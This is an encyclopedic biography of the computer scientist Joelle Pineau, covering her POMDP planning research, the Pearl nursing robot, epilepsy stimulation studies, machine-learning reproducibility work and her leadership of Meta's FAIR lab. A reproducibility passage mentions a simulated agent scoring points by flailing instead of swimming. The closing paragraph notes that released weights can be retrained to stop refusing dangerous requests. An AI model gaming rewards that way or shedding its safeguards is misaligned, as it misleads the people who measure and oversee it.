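# Joelle Pineau: career and public work

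## Education and doctoral research on robots that plan under uncertainty

Joelle Pineau (born 1974) is a Canadian computer scientist who works on machine learning and robotics. She earned a bachelor's degree in systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo in 1998 and a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. She then became a professor at McGill University in Montreal, where her projects included a robotic wheelchair called SmartWheeler and research on epilepsy. In 2017 she became head of the new Montreal laboratory of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the research lab of the company now called Meta, and she later led all of FAIR. She left Meta in May 2025 and that August became chief AI officer at Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses and public bodies. The Royal Society of Canada elected her a fellow in 2023, in part for her work on planning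 under uncertainty, the subject of her doctorate.

### Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon

At Waterloo, Pineau helped train a speech recognition system for helicopter pilots. The system needed recordings of women's voices, but no female pilots were available, so she recorded herself in the cockpit, imitating a pilot's typical level of stress. Her first job was at Canada's natural resources ministry, where she developed models for using solar energy in aquaculture. She then went to Carnegie Mellon for a master's degree and a doctorate in robotics, with Sebastian Thrun and Geoffrey Gordon as her thesis advisers.

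Pineau's doctoral research addressed how a machine can act on a signal that may be wrong, a problem that a speech recogniser in a noisy cockpit poses on a small scale. In *Tractable Planning Under Uncertainty*, Pineau (2004) argued that robots can plan for large problems of this kind if the planner exploits their structure, and she proposed two algorithms. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) plans for a small number of well-chosen situations, while PolCA+ breaks one large problem into a hierarchy of small ones. PBVI belongs to her doctoral work, since the thesis abstract includes it as one of the two algorithms, although some accounts of her career place it in her master's thesis.

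Both algorithms are planning methods that start from a complete model of how the world responds to the robot. Pineau later worked in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes this as learning by trial and error in a dynamic environment.

### Acting on a belief

The model behind the thesis is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is older than Pineau's work; control theorists and operations researchers developed it from the 1960s onward. It has the following parts:

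- a finite set S of states of the world, a set A of actions and a set Z of observations;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, z), the chance of observing z when action a has led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward t steps ahead count for γ to the power t.

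In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent aims to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Pineau (2013) taught in *A POMDP Tutorial* that the states, actions, transitions and rewards are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). However, the agent cannot see the state and has only observations.

An agent could remember everything it has done and observed, but that record grows without end. A belief, the probability the agent gives to each possible state, summarises the record without losing anything that matters for the choice of action. After action a and observation z, the old belief b becomes the new belief b′:

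b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then raises the probability of states that fit the observation and lowers that of states that do not, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

The standard illustration of planning under uncertainty is the tiger problem, a textbook exercise that is not Pineau's. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the correct side 85% of the time. At the start, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5, and opening either door is worth −45 on average. If the first listen indicates left, the belief rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door is still worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second listen agrees, the belief becomes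 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. If the second listen disagrees, the belief falls back to 0.5.

Listening never brings a reward by itself, but a planner that works with beliefs still chooses to listen because doing so changes the value of later actions. How long it should keep listening depends on the discount factor. If the game ends when a door opens, a third listen is still worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.95, while at 0.75 it is better to open the door after two.

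### Why exact planning explodes

A plan's payoffs, one for each state, form a vector. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the belief's probabilities. The tiger problem has three one-step plans. With the payoff for "tiger on the left" first, their vectors are (−1, −1) for listening, (−100, 10) for opening the left door and (10, −100) for opening the right door. The best value at any belief is the highest that any vector gives there.

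An exact solver looks one step further ahead by combining a first action with a choice of follow-up plan for every observation that might come next. With |A| actions and |Z| observations, this step, called a backup, can create |A| × |V|^|Z| new vectors from |V| old ones. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so 3 vectors can become 3 × 3² = 27 after one backup, 3 × 27² = 2,187 after two, and more than 14 million after three. A solver can prune vectors that are not the best at any belief, but checking each one means solving a linear program.

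In August 2003, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun used the name "curse of history" in *Point-based value iteration* for the exponential growth in the number of possible sequences of actions and observations as a plan gets longer. They distinguished it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which comes from the number of states. Their main claim was that the curse of history is the greater obstacle in most problems, and that many real problems would become manageable without it.

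In *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, a longer journal treatment that first appeared in 2006, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) noted that robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time, but exact planning appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

### Point-based value iteration

An agent will never hold most of the mathematically possible beliefs, so PBVI plans for a chosen set B of beliefs and keeps at most one vector for each.

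1. Start with B containing only the initial belief, and with a vector so pessimistic that it cannot overstate the value: the worst possible reward, received forever.
2. For every action, every observation and every existing vector, compute what that vector is worth one step earlier.
3. Take one belief b from B. For each action, pick the best of these projected vectors at b for each observation, and add them to the immediate reward. This leaves one candidate vector per action. Keep the candidate with the highest value at b, drop the others, and do the same for every other belief in B.
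4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plan reaches far enough ahead.
5. Enlarge B and return to step 2. From each belief in B, simulate every action once, drawing the outcome and the observation at random from the model. Of the new beliefs that result, add the one that lies farthest from everything already in B.

PBVI saves computation in step 3. An exact solver builds every combination of follow-up plans, because a different combination may be best at each of infinitely many beliefs. At a single belief, only the best combination matters, and the solver can find it one observation at a time. If B holds the tiger beliefs 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97, PBVI never keeps more than three vectors, however many steps it looks ahead. Step 5 would find these beliefs or their mirror images by itself. Listening from 0.5 leads to 0.85 or 0.15, while in the usual version opening a door restarts the game at 0.5, which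 adds no new belief.

Each vector the solver keeps also gives a value at every other belief, so it provides a sensible plan for beliefs near the chosen one. Older grid methods stored a single number per point and had to interpolate between points. The solver can stop at any time with a usable policy and improve it later by adding beliefs, which is what "anytime" means in the title.

How much can this lose? Let δ be the largest distance from any belief the agent could reach to the nearest belief in B, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The payoffs of two plans can differ by at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ) in any state, so one backup adds an error of at most that amount times δ. Later backups pass the error on, shrunk by γ each time, and the total stays below

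(Rmax − Rmin) × δ / (1 − γ)²

The bound falls as the chosen beliefs cover the reachable ones more densely, which is why step 5 adds the farthest candidate. It is a weak guarantee of quality. With the tiger rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 44,000 × δ, but no plan can be more than 2,200 worse than the best one, so the bound is informative only when every reachable belief lies within 0.05 of a chosen one. Pineau and colleagues called it quite loose and valued it mainly as a guide to which beliefs to add. The bound also covers only the estimated value, not the resulting behaviour, and on one of their maze problems performance dipped for a while as the set of beliefs grew.

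Other researchers had already updated plans at selected beliefs, as the 2003 paper acknowledges. Some had tried choosing the beliefs by simulation and found it no better than choosing at random, which Pineau and colleagues attributed to small test problems. The University of Ottawa's 2026 biography, *Joëlle Pineau*, credits her with having "pioneered" algorithms for making decisions without full knowledge of the situation. That is fair if it refers to making such planning work at a larger scale, but the model and the basic idea of planning at selected points came from others.

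### The Tag experiment

The 2003 paper used Tag, a robot version of laser tag, to test PBVI on a problem larger than the usual mazes. The robot chases an opponent through 29 cells. It always knows its own position but cannot see the opponent unless both are in the same cell. The opponent, who knows where the robot is, moves away with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, +10 for attempting a tag when the opponent is there, and −10 for attempting one when it is not. The problem has 870 states, counting both positions and the final "tagged" condition, with 5 actions and 30 observations. This made it about ten times the size of most test problems then in use. A single exact backup could produce more than 10²⁰ vectors before pruning.

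Pineau and colleagues ran PBVI ten times and tested each run from 100 random starting positions. The policy improved steadily as PBVI added beliefs. Their baseline, QMDP, did not produce a good policy on Tag. QMDP is a fast approximation that accounts for present uncertainty but assumes it will vanish after the next step, so it cannot plan a long search for information. The team also compared ways of choosing beliefs. The choice mattered little on the smaller problems, provided the beliefs were reachable, but on Tag the farthest-candidate rule clearly worked best.

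For the journal article, they ran Tag again with a better rule, greedy error reduction. It estimates the error at each candidate belief, weights that error by the chance of reaching the belief, and adds the candidate that should reduce the error bound most. By then two rival solvers had appeared. HSVI keeps upper and lower limits on each belief's value and uses the gap between them to decide where to look next. Perseus gathers thousands of beliefs by random exploration and updates only some of them in each round, since improving one belief often improves nearby beliefs too.

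| Method on Tag | Average reward | Opponent tagged | Planning time (seconds) | Beliefs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSVI | −6.37 | 100% | 10,113 | not reported |
| PBVI with greedy error reduction | −6.75 | 100% | 8,946 | 256 |
| Perseus | −6.85 | not reported | 3,076 | 10,000 |
| QMDP | −16.62 | 19% | 1.33 | none |
| Incremental Pruning (exact) | −19.9 | 0% | over 24 hours | none |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different computers. HSVI's lead in reward over PBVI is within the margin of error (±0.39) that Pineau and colleagues reported for their own result. Perseus reached almost the same score in about a third of the time, though it needed about forty times as many beliefs. All three scored far higher than QMDP. They are all point-based, so the later solvers improved on the 2003 method mostly by changing which beliefs to pick and in what order to update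 them.

### Pearl, the nursing robot

The practical side of the doctorate was Nursebot, a project that Thrun and other researchers in health care and computer science at three universities had founded in 1998 to build mobile robots that could help elderly people and their nurses. Its robot, Pearl, had laser range finders, cameras, a microphone, a touch-screen, a moving head and two handlebars. Pearl's two jobs were to remind people of appointments and to walk them there. Walking with residents takes nurses a lot of time because some residents move at only 5 centimetres a second.

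*Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) describes five full days of tests of the robot Pearl in a retirement community near Pittsburgh. On the first three days, Pearl handed out sweets and talked with whoever came by. The last two days were formal trials, with 12 scenarios involving six elderly residents who had mild cognitive, perceptual or physical limitations and about five minutes of training each. Pearl had to find the person, give a timed reminder, lead the way to the appointment and answer questions on topics such as the weather. It completed every scenario without outside help and delivered every reminder. In one scenario, the resident told Pearl she needed no guidance, and it returned to its base.

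In earlier trials, the speech recogniser was badly adjusted and Pearl drove at a fixed speed, which was nearly always too fast or too slow for the person behind it. The team then gave the touch-screen a larger role and made the robot match the person's pace. They did not compare Pearl with human helpers or measure health or independence, so the final results are evidence only that such a robot could do the job for a few people on a few days. The team claimed only "some evidence" that the idea was feasible.

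The planner decided when Pearl had enough information to act. It used 516 states to represent where the robot and the person might be, what the person might have said and what each might be trying to do. In one recorded exchange, the speech recogniser returned a garbled request that began with "go to the". Pearl asked where to go, received more noise, asked the person to confirm the place, and set off only once the recogniser had picked up the word "bedroom". As in the tiger problem, the robot could accept a small penalty for gathering information to avoid a serious mistake. Each question carried a penalty of 1, and the correct action earned a reward of 100.

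Pineau and colleagues tested whether this caution helped by comparing the planner with an MDP controller, which treats the recogniser's best guess as correct. For the user whose speech was hardest to recognise, the MDP controller finished sooner because it asked no clarifying questions, but it made many more errors. In a second comparison, the planner made fewer errors when its model gave a wrong movement a larger penalty than a question than when all actions had the same penalty.

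Pearl's planner used a hierarchical POMDP, the approach that PolCA+ represents in the thesis, rather than PBVI. It split the robot's actions into groups, such as moving and informing, and solved a smaller problem for each. In the thesis abstract, Pineau cited the robot's successful deployment as proof that POMDP controllers had become "a reality". The deployment therefore supports her hierarchical work much more directly than her point-based work.

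Pineau and colleagues also tested PBVI on a simulated nursing-home task. They divided a robot-made map of a real building into 26 two-metre cells and set the robot to find a patient who wandered at random and retreated when it came near. The possible combinations of robot and patient positions gave 676 states. They planned until the robot found the patient in 99% of trials, then moved the policy to a separate robot simulator that did not follow the planning model exactly. In one run the robot reached the door of a side room and went in to search. When it returned to the same spot a little later, its belief about the patient's location had changed, so it turned down the corridor and found the patient at the far end. Under QMDP the robot went partway down the corridor, returned to the doorway and stopped there, because the patient was equally likely to be in any of three directions.

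A finer map would have required far more computation. PBVI limits the curse of history, but the work of updating each vector still grows with the square of the number of states. Shrinking the cells from two metres to one would multiply the states by about 16 and that work by about 250.

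## Professor at McGill: medical research and reproducible results

Pineau moved to McGill after finishing her doctorate in 2004. She co-founded the Reasoning and Learning Lab in the School of Computer Science and was still co-leading it in 2025, according to University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*. Sources describe her rank differently. On her McGill page, Pineau describes herself as a professor and William Dawson Scholar, a title she has held since 2015. The Reasoning and Learning Lab's *Joelle Pineau* and University Affairs both use "associate professor", and Mila's *Joelle Pineau* uses both terms. These descriptions may not conflict, since "professor" can also mean university faculty of any rank.

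She is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute conceived by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Mila has more than 40 professors and about 500 students from McGill, the Université de Montréal and other institutions. Its researchers choose their own projects, and the institute provides the resources. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair under the national AI strategy in 2018 and renewed the chair in 2023, according to CIFAR's profile *Joelle Pineau*.

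### From a wheelchair to brain stimulation

At McGill, Pineau continued to work on robots that assist people, as she had with Nursebot. She co-founded SmartWheeler, a project to build a motorised wheelchair that accepts speech and other forms of instruction, so its user does not have to steer every movement by hand. Like Pearl, the chair has to decide when to act on an instruction it may have misheard.

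The lab's epilepsy research used reinforcement learning on recordings of brain activity because nobody had a good enough model of how a brain moves into and out of a seizure. Pearl's planner, by contrast, started from a model of how the world responds to the robot.

Up to 30% of people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs. One alternative is deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses into the brain. An open-loop device delivers pulses on a preset schedule, while a closed-loop device adjusts them in response to the brain's activity. Fewer pulses mean less risk of tissue damage and a longer battery life, which matters because replacing the battery requires surgery.

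Guez, Vincent and colleagues, in *Adaptive Treatment of Epilepsy via Batch-mode Reinforcement Learning* (2008), worked with recordings from slices of rat brain. The slices lay in a bath containing 4-aminopyridine, a drug that induces seizure-like activity. The team divided each recording into overlapping frames of about 16 seconds, with a new frame starting every two seconds, and labelled by hand which frames showed a seizure. The learning problem had three parts:

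- The state was a list of 114 numbers summarising the recent signal, mostly its strength at different frequencies.
- The actions were no stimulation, or stimulation at 0.2, 0.5 or 1 pulse per second (Hz).
- The reward depended on whether there was a seizure and whether the stimulator was on.

| | Stimulation off | Stimulation on |
|---|---|---|
| No seizure | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Seizure | −1.00 | −1.04 |

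The penalty is thus 0.04 for each two-second step of stimulation and about 1 for each step of seizure. Ignoring the discount factor, 50 seconds of stimulation is worthwhile if it prevents two seconds of seizure. Guez and colleagues chose this ratio arbitrarily and described the trade-off behind it as unresolved.

An untrained controller that experimented on a patient could do harm, so the team used a method that learns entirely from existing records. Each record holds a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The method, fitted Q iteration, estimates the long-term value Q of taking an action in a state. It begins with the immediate reward and then repeatedly looks one step further ahead:

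Qₖ(s, a) = r + γ × max Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′), taking the best next action a′

After each round, a set of regression trees learns to predict these values from the 114 numbers, so the controller can estimate values for brain states that are not in the records. The finished controller picks the action with the highest estimated value.

Guez and colleagues trained the controller on four slices and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each slice had been the test once. They estimated that the controller would lead to 25% fewer seizures than 1 Hz stimulation, the best fixed strategy, while using a tenth of the stimulation. However, the controller never stimulated a slice. The team looked only at moments when its choice matched what the experimenters had done, and counted how many were seizures. The tissue had reached each of those moments under the experimenters' schedule, so the estimate is weak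 evidence of what would happen if the controller set the stimulation.

In *Adaptive Control of Epileptiform Excitability in an In Vitro Model*, Panuccio, Guez and colleagues later used a controller to stimulate living tissue. They trained it on about 12 hours of recordings from eight slices and tested it on 11 others. It could stimulate at 0.5, 1 or 2 Hz or not at all, and was designed to minimise a penalty based mainly on seizure-like activity and partly on stimulation frequency. Each test slice first received 1 Hz pacing, then adaptive stimulation. Nine of the slices then received evenly spaced pulses at the controller's average rate for that slice. A period without stimulation preceded each protocol.

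| Protocol | Share of time in seizure-like activity beforehand | Share during stimulation | Slices with any such activity during stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1 Hz | 0.24 | 0.02 | 5 of 11 |
| Adaptive controller | 0.16 | 0.01 | 3 of 11 |
| Evenly spaced, same average rate | 0.16 | 0.05 | 4 of 9 |

All three protocols significantly reduced seizure-like activity. The controller used fewer pulses than 1 Hz pacing in most slices, which supports the earlier finding that it could reduce stimulation, but not the tenfold figure. A test found no significant difference in suppression among the three protocols (p = 0.13), which Panuccio and colleagues attributed to the small sample. They still wrote in their introduction that evenly spaced pulses were less effective than the controller, a stronger claim than the test supports.

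They suggested that the controller could also be run for a while to find a suitable fixed frequency for an individual patient. That would matter more in people than in these slices, where 1 Hz already worked consistently. Other groups have since applied reinforcement learning to brain stimulation for purposes other than controlling seizures. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* cites energy savings of 63% to 67% with the therapeutic effect maintained.

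### What it means to reproduce a result

Eleven slices were too few to distinguish between three protocols, and each extra slice takes a lot of laboratory work. Machine learning researchers often struggled to obtain each other's results, even though experiments that run entirely on a computer should be much easier to repeat. From 2017, Pineau became one of the field's best-known advocates of fixing this.

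"Reproducing" a result can mean several things. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, adopted four terms that depend on whether the data and the analysis stay the same:

| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Reproducible | Robust |
| Different data | Replicable | Generalisable |

In the epilepsy research, rerunning the original code on the recordings from the original five slices would test whether the result is reproducible, and running it on new slices would test whether the result is replicable. Running a rewritten program on the original recordings would test whether the result is robust, and running that program on new slices would test whether the conclusion generalises. Reproducibility is the least demanding of the four, because a result can be reproducible and still wrong if the original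 code contains a mistake.

### The random-seed study

A learning program makes many random choices, such as the starting values of its neural network. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so changing the seed changes the run even when everything else is identical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam, Pineau and three colleagues tested how much the seed and other details affect results. They studied four widely used algorithms, TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR, mainly on simulated bodies that learn to move.

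In the best-known experiment, Pineau and her colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference. A researcher comparing two algorithms this way could therefore publish a difference caused only by the seeds as an improvement.

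There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split shows that such an accident can happen, but not how often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs per task on a set of Atari games produced false positives more than half the time. Several widely cited improvements on those games vanished or reversed once the team accounted for statistical uncertainty. They recommended dropping the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging, to reduce the influence of a few lucky or unlucky seeds.

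Seeds were only one of the problems that Henderson and colleagues found. With the same settings, three published versions of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. Enlarging PPO's policy network cut its average on Hopper, a one-legged jumper, from 2,790 points to 61. The choice of task could also reverse a ranking, as their average scores for the four algorithms show:

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
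|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, while TRPO did the opposite. Reporting only the HalfCheetah results would make DDPG look like the best method. A rising score can also mislead, because an agent on Swimmer can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. Henderson and colleagues therefore advised researchers to show the learned behaviour as well as the score.

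They also advised researchers to run many seeds, test differences for statistical significance, publish their code and report every setting for both the new method and the baselines. They suggested using power analysis to decide how many runs to do, rather than recommending a specific number, because an unstable algorithm needs more runs than a stable one. In this analysis, a researcher artificially raises the existing scores, for example by 25%, and checks how often a statistical test on resampled data detects the change. If the test usually misses it, the experiment needs more runs.

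Their own comparisons did not fully meet this standard. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the deep reinforcement learning papers they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and that their own paper did too. The ten-run experiment was an exception. The figures for network size and code versions each come from five runs, so they are better evidence that these details matter than of exactly how much they matter.

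### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

Researchers can easily ignore advice in a paper, but a conference has more leverage because they want to publish there. Pineau served as reproducibility chair of the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference, which received 6,743 submissions that year. Its reproducibility programme consisted of a code policy, a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist.

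Earlier work by Edward Raff suggested that better reporting could help. He tried to replicate results from 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Pineau and colleagues noted that authors who trusted their results may have been readier to help, but the gap could also have a simpler explanation, which is that many papers leave out details a reader needs.

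**Code policy.** NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Authors could supply it as late as the final version, submit a cleaned-up reimplementation, and withhold private data or commercial software if they explained why. At submission, 40% of papers came with code. By the final version, 74.4% of accepted papers did, compared with less than half in 2018. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which encouraged code more strongly and considered it in decisions, reached 67% in 2019. The NeurIPS share therefore rose without a requirement, though it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise was due to the policy and how much to a habit that was already spreading.

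In 5,298 survey responses, reviewers reported that a paper had come with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. In 3,881 responses about papers without code, reviewers wished they had it.

In the reproducibility challenge, volunteers chose accepted papers, tried to reproduce their main results and published reports that anyone could read. Participants from 73 institutions claimed 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted, and 84 reports went through review. Many participants were students doing the work as a final course project. The organisers did not give papers a reproducibility score, because most reports found that some claims held up better than others.

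Authors had to fill in a checklist at submission and again for the final version, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question. The questions covered the description of the method, the assumptions and proofs behind any theory, and the experiments, including the number of runs, the range of settings tried and the computers used. Authors answered that they had described their method clearly in 97% of submissions, and that they had defined the statistics they reported in 87%. Two years after the random-seed study, authors of 36% of submissions still judged that error bars, which show how much results vary, did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject, so many of those 36% must have contained experiments.

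### Objections and replies

A ticked box is the author's own statement and does not prove that anyone else can reproduce the result. When authors said at submission that they had provided code, at least one reviewer confirmed it in 71.5% of cases. Some of the unconfirmed answers may have been true, since reviewers could have overlooked a link, but the gap is too large to treat the answers as verified. Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of the answers as an open question. They also wrote that reproducible research requires cultural and organisational change, "not just a code submission policy or a checklist".

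Pineau and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the research. They found that 34% of reviewers considered the checklist answers useful, and that those reviewers gave higher scores. They took this as a sign that the checklist helps both reviewers and authors. But a careful paper is likely to have both a high score and informative checklist answers, so the link could exist even if the checklist changed nothing. The best supporting evidence they cite comes from medicine, where the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials led to more complete reports, which make results easier to check, though researchers still have to check them.

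Another objection is that few groups can afford to rerun a very large experiment, even with all the code and data. Pineau and colleagues replied that other researchers had reproduced both the Go-playing system AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months of their release. For Go they cited ELF OpenGo, which came from Facebook's own AI researchers. This shows that one wealthy laboratory can check another's work, which is valuable, but it does little to help a university group or a conference reviewer do the same. ELF OpenGo was also a reimplementation, so by the definitions above it tested more than reproducibility.

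Pineau and colleagues had firmer answers to some other complaints about the code policy. Researchers who cannot release medical or financial data can add results on a public dataset. Companies worried about proprietary software, yet most accepted papers from industry had code by the final version. Critics also warned that sharing code spreads any mistakes in it, and that rewriting a method from its description is a better test. Pineau and colleagues agreed that rewriting is valuable, but replied that the original code can help with it, and that checking a result with that code is much easier than reproducing it from scratch.

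In 2020, ICML and the language-processing conference EMNLP adapted the checklist, and that year's reproducibility challenge covered papers from seven conferences.

### Academic honours

In 2016 the Royal Society of Canada admitted Pineau to its College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists, which recognises an emerging generation of researchers. In 2018 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made her a fellow, and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council awarded her an E.W.R. Steacie Memorial Fellowship. Her group was then using medical charts, X-ray images, clinical notes and laboratory reports to develop new treatment strategies. She received a Governor General's Innovation Award in 2019 for leadership in applying AI and machine learning to personalised medicine. The Royal Society of Canada elected her a full fellow in 2023, citing her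 research in machine learning, particularly planning under uncertainty and Bayesian learning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives.

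## Leading Meta's AI research lab, 2017 to 2025

Pineau was already working for Facebook when she ran the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS. She became head of a new FAIR laboratory in Montreal in September 2017 (Hemmadi, *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*, 2025). In her farewell post, quoted in Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure*, she dates her arrival at the company to May 2017, so she seems to have joined a few months before the lab opened.

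FAIR was then less than four years old. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun founded it in December 2013 to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all" (Goldman, 2025, *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*). Google and Microsoft also have research labs in Montreal. Some Canadian founders have complained that foreign-owned labs drain talent and inventions from the country (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*). Pineau later gave Canada's technological independence as one of her reasons for leaving Meta.

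### Her posts and her time at McGill

Pineau later became co-managing director of FAIR and vice-president of AI research, titles that Meta's profile of her lists without dates. In March 2023 she took charge of the whole research network, which had about 1,000 employees by 2025. In 2017 she had taken over only the Montreal lab, though some accounts date her leadership of FAIR to that year.

During her last 18 months at Meta, from about the end of 2023, Pineau also worked on AI strategy for the whole company. She told University Affairs that Zuckerberg approached her directly because he wanted to turn the business towards AI and needed someone who understood the technology and could explain it in lay terms. She explained opportunities and risks to other executives and defended decisions such as keeping Meta's research open while competitors were closing their models.

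FAIR's position in the company weakened in the same period. Meta had put the lab in its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, in 2022, and many researchers left. In January 2024 it moved FAIR into the product organisation, where Pineau reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. She therefore gained a voice in company strategy at about the time the lab lost some of its independence.

She kept her McGill post throughout. For several years she split her time equally between the university and the company, and in the last few years the split was closer to 80% industry and 20% university. Such arrangements are common in medicine, where doctors often combine teaching with clinical practice, but they were almost unheard of in McGill's Faculty of Science when she started. Pineau argued that industry gave her a better understanding of practical problems and that the university gave her more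 freedom to explore new ideas. Holding both posts risked conflicts of interest, which she said she managed by declaring them and accounting carefully for her time. By 2025 she had two or three students left to supervise.

Some of Pineau's research from these years involved both McGill and Meta. Koustuv Sinha, one of her McGill doctoral students, worked with her and others on CLUTRR (2019), a test of whether a program can read a short story about a family and infer a relationship the story doesn't state. For a 2021 paper whose title includes the phrase "Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little", Sinha, Pineau and their colleagues trained language models on sentences whose words were in random order. After further training on normal text, the models still did well on many standard tests, which suggests that those tests require little knowledge of word order.

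### Degrees of openness

Pineau's main public cause at Meta was open research, but "open" can describe very different releases.

| What the lab releases | What outsiders can do | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Study the method and try to rebuild it | Code, weights and data |
| Code | Run the method and train their own version | The trained model, and the computers to train one |
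| Weights for research only | Run, test and modify the trained model | Permission to use it commercially |
| Weights under a commercial licence with conditions | Build products as well | Freedom from the licence's limits, and the training data |
| Open source in the strict sense | Use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose | The full training data, in some cases |

The last row follows the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024. The Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its AI definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

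Meta's language models have moved along this scale, but none of the models below reached the last row.

| Model | Release | Terms for the weights | Pineau's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Research only, on request | One of the lab's leaders |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Research only, on request | One of the lab's leaders; head of all FAIR a month later |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Commercial use with conditions | Head of FAIR |
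| Llama 3 and Llama 4 | 2024 and 2025 | Commercial use with conditions | Head of FAIR, but a product team led the work |

OPT-175B had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. Anyone could download smaller versions of OPT, but researchers had to apply for the largest. Meta also released the training code and a logbook of the team's hardware failures and restarts. Pineau had asked authors at NeurIPS to share similar material.

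The first LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta again approved researchers case by case and ruled out commercial use. Llama 2 was the larger change, since businesses could build products on it. Under its licence, companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users still needed separate permission from Meta, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model.

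Pineau is not an author of the OPT, LLaMA or Llama 2 papers, so her contribution was to lead the researchers and argue for release. Goldman credits "Pineau and FAIR" with developing both LLaMA and Llama 2, while Hemmadi credits FAIR only with helping to develop the first generation. The Llama 2 paper gives its authors' affiliation as GenAI, Meta's generative AI product group, so FAIR should probably share the credit for that model. After Llama 2, a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri took over, mostly sidelining FAIR. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice-president for generative AI, led the release of Llama 4.

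### The case for releasing models

Pineau called open access to models like LLaMA her "passion project". She told University Affairs that she stayed at Meta because it was, at the time, the only company doing cutting-edge research on large models while practising open science. This openness allowed researchers elsewhere to build on the results, and she pointed to uses of LLaMA in education, health and law.

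Her argument is also relevant to the problem critics had raised about the cost of reproducing research. A university group that cannot afford to train a large model can often still run one. With the weights, it can test Meta's claims about the model's behaviour, look for biases or adapt the model to a language that Meta neglected. To check how training produced that behaviour, it would also need the data and a great deal of computing power.

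She said FAIR had shared more than 1,000 research artefacts (code, models and datasets), which had been downloaded more than 2.7 billion times. That averages about 2.7 million downloads each, although a few popular items could account for most of the total. Download counts also include repeated downloads of the same file by software. The figures are good evidence that FAIR's work was widely available, but they do not show how many people used it or what they achieved with it.

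The main objection to releasing weights is that a lab cannot recall them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault, block a user or shut the model down, but it cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

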